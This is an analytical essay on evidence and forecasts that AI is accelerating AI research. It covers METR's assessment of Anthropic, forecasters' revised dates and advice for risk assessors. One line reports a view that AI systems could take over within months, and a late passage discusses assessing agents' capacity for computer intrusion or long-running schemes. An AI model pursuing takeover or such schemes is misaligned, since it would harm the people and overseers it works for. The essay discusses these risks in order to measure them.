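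One reply is that fast work can partly replace good judgment. Under Amdahl's law, nothing can make up for the slow part. Economists often use the Cobb–Douglas function instead, in which more of one input can compensate for less of another. With the same 80% share and hundredfold speed-up, it gives an overall speed-up of 100 to the power 0.8, or about 40-fold, compared with 4.8-fold under Amdahl's law.

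Real research probably lies somewhere between the two. A researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they try far more with AI (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Greenblatt also thinks that very fast engineers with mediocre judgment would speed up AI research a lot, because much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal work. Speed helps less when each test is expensive. Greenblatt expected that AI that excelled only at easily checked tasks would speed up research moderately before companies got stuck on something else. In April, he thought agents were at least several years from matching the best human experts at getting results from expensive experiments.

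Another reply is that agents increasingly do the preparation themselves, as they did when they wrote simulators for the ARC-AGI-3 games. If an agent can turn an unprepared task into a prepared one, *k* shrinks without human help. But the agent has to understand the goal well enough to write the right test. This can fail, as when Claude Fable 5's completion checker left out the same four experiments as its schedule.

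People who doubt the bottleneck argument can also point to how quickly agents have improved on new kinds of test. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from below 1% to 99.9% within months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and AI experts had both underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

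But some forecasts predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, an estimate they later revised to 75%. The tests that agents mastered fastest also let them check their work quickly. The tasks requiring judgment that Kinniment and colleagues added in November are newer, so it's too early to say whether agents will master them as quickly.

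### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From August to October, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

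Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

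Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. They cover details of possible bottlenecks, which bear directly on Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration, but that readers can't see the analysis behind that finding.

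The assessment provides little direct evidence about work that isn't well specified. The index consists of benchmarks, and METR is uncertain how their scores relate to broader ability. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also finds it unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

There is some indirect evidence, however. Nobody prepared Anthropic's research as a test, so if AI is the main cause of the acceleration, it is already useful in real, untidy work. But it may be useful mostly for the tidy parts, while people choose the questions and judge the answers. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. The gains in the index may also come mainly from research that is easy to check, in which case other abilities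 could be improving more slowly.

Researchers would have to work more than twice as fast to double progress. Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

She starts from the fact that AI progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and she uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a Cobb–Douglas function that gives the two equal weight, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. The easiest improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she raises the estimate to about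 tenfold.

This roughly agrees with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, though METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. If both figures are right, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress, so something is already holding research back, even though progress is still accelerating.

### Forecasts since METR's assessment

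The assessment led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would prefer a staff of only AI researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

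They handle the gap by estimating "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Extrapolating research taste from the recent rate of AI progress gives a date of July or September 2027. This treats judgment as a separate skill but assumes it keeps pace with progress measured mostly on benchmarks. If Greenblatt is right that judgment lags behind, the date should be later.

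They also updated their full model to match METR's estimate, which moved the model's median date to February 2027. The unadjusted model had fitted badly, since even its most aggressive version, from August, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

Their extrapolation of how much AI speeds up researchers' work gives a later date, mid-2028. They had used a similar method for programming in August. Kokotajlo's median estimate then was that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. If an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, the wait is

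$$T = 5\,\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. This is a better way to allow for missing preparation than choosing a time horizon, because it measures people doing their actual jobs. Its main weakness is that most of the data are employees' own estimates. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of fourfold in April, while a METR study of developers had found between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold.

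Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more cautious about 2027. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

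| Forecaster | Forecast | Treatment of work that isn't well specified |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 for an Automated Coder | Included in his guess that a one-year horizon at 80% success is enough |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Just under 30% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Treated separately, with slower progress in judgment |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 for an Automated Coder, depending on the forecaster | Partly included in estimates of how much AI speeds up real programming |
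| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | Estimated as research taste, which rises with overall progress |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year on a simple extrapolation, if acceleration compounds | No separate estimate |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | No separate estimate |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | No date, and no explosive progress from checkable tasks alone | A possible bottleneck |

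The dates aren't directly comparable because the milestones differ. Greenblatt's figure also predates METR's assessment, and according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

None of these forecasts uses a measured success rate on unprepared tasks, because nobody has a good one. Testing the assumption about research taste would be especially valuable, since the November forecast depends on it. Forecasters could run a test such as TasteVal on each new generation of models and compare the trend in its results with the trend in benchmark scores.

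### When the direction of error is unknown

Benchmarks can also make agents look weaker than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled with a better harness. Greenblatt thinks the harness matters most on very large tasks, especially those whose text takes up at least a third of what a model can consider at once. Incidental obstacles, such as a missing password, also lower scores.

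Studies of people using AI have a similar problem. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of how much AI speeds up software developers was probably too low, because developers who expected to benefit most were less likely to take part. Developers also left out tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot.

Public tests also come late. Brinsa notes that a company can be using a model internally while the public record still ends with the previous generation. An assessor who looks only at released models may therefore underestimate what the company's agents can already do.

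A risk assessor who doesn't know which error is larger should work out the consequences of both. In the working-year example, the measured trend gives a wait of 20 months. If weak elicitation makes agents look four times worse than they are, the wait falls to 13 months. If the dangerous work lacks help worth a factor of 20, it rises to 36. A safeguard that takes 18 months to build would be late only in the first case, but the assessor may still want to start now. If being late costs *L*, starting early costs *C*, and the chance that an early start is needed is *p*, starting is worthwhile when

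$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If being late would cost ten times as much as starting early, a chance of more than 10% is enough.

The assessor can also narrow the range by testing first with thorough elicitation and then with only the help the real task would offer.

How much to correct an agent's benchmark score depends on the danger being forecast. Someone using an agent to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, and can often practise on a copy of the software, so it would be a mistake to lower the agent's score because the task is unprepared. A larger correction makes sense for a scheme that takes months and depends on the reactions of many people, because the agent gets little feedback and few chances to try again.

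Developers have information that outsiders lack, so assessors should ask for it. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of the company's model weren't misleading.

Assessors should also report a central estimate with a range, not just whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's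 early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration allows for this kind of uncertainty, because it applies when the company observes or expects a doubling of progress. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.
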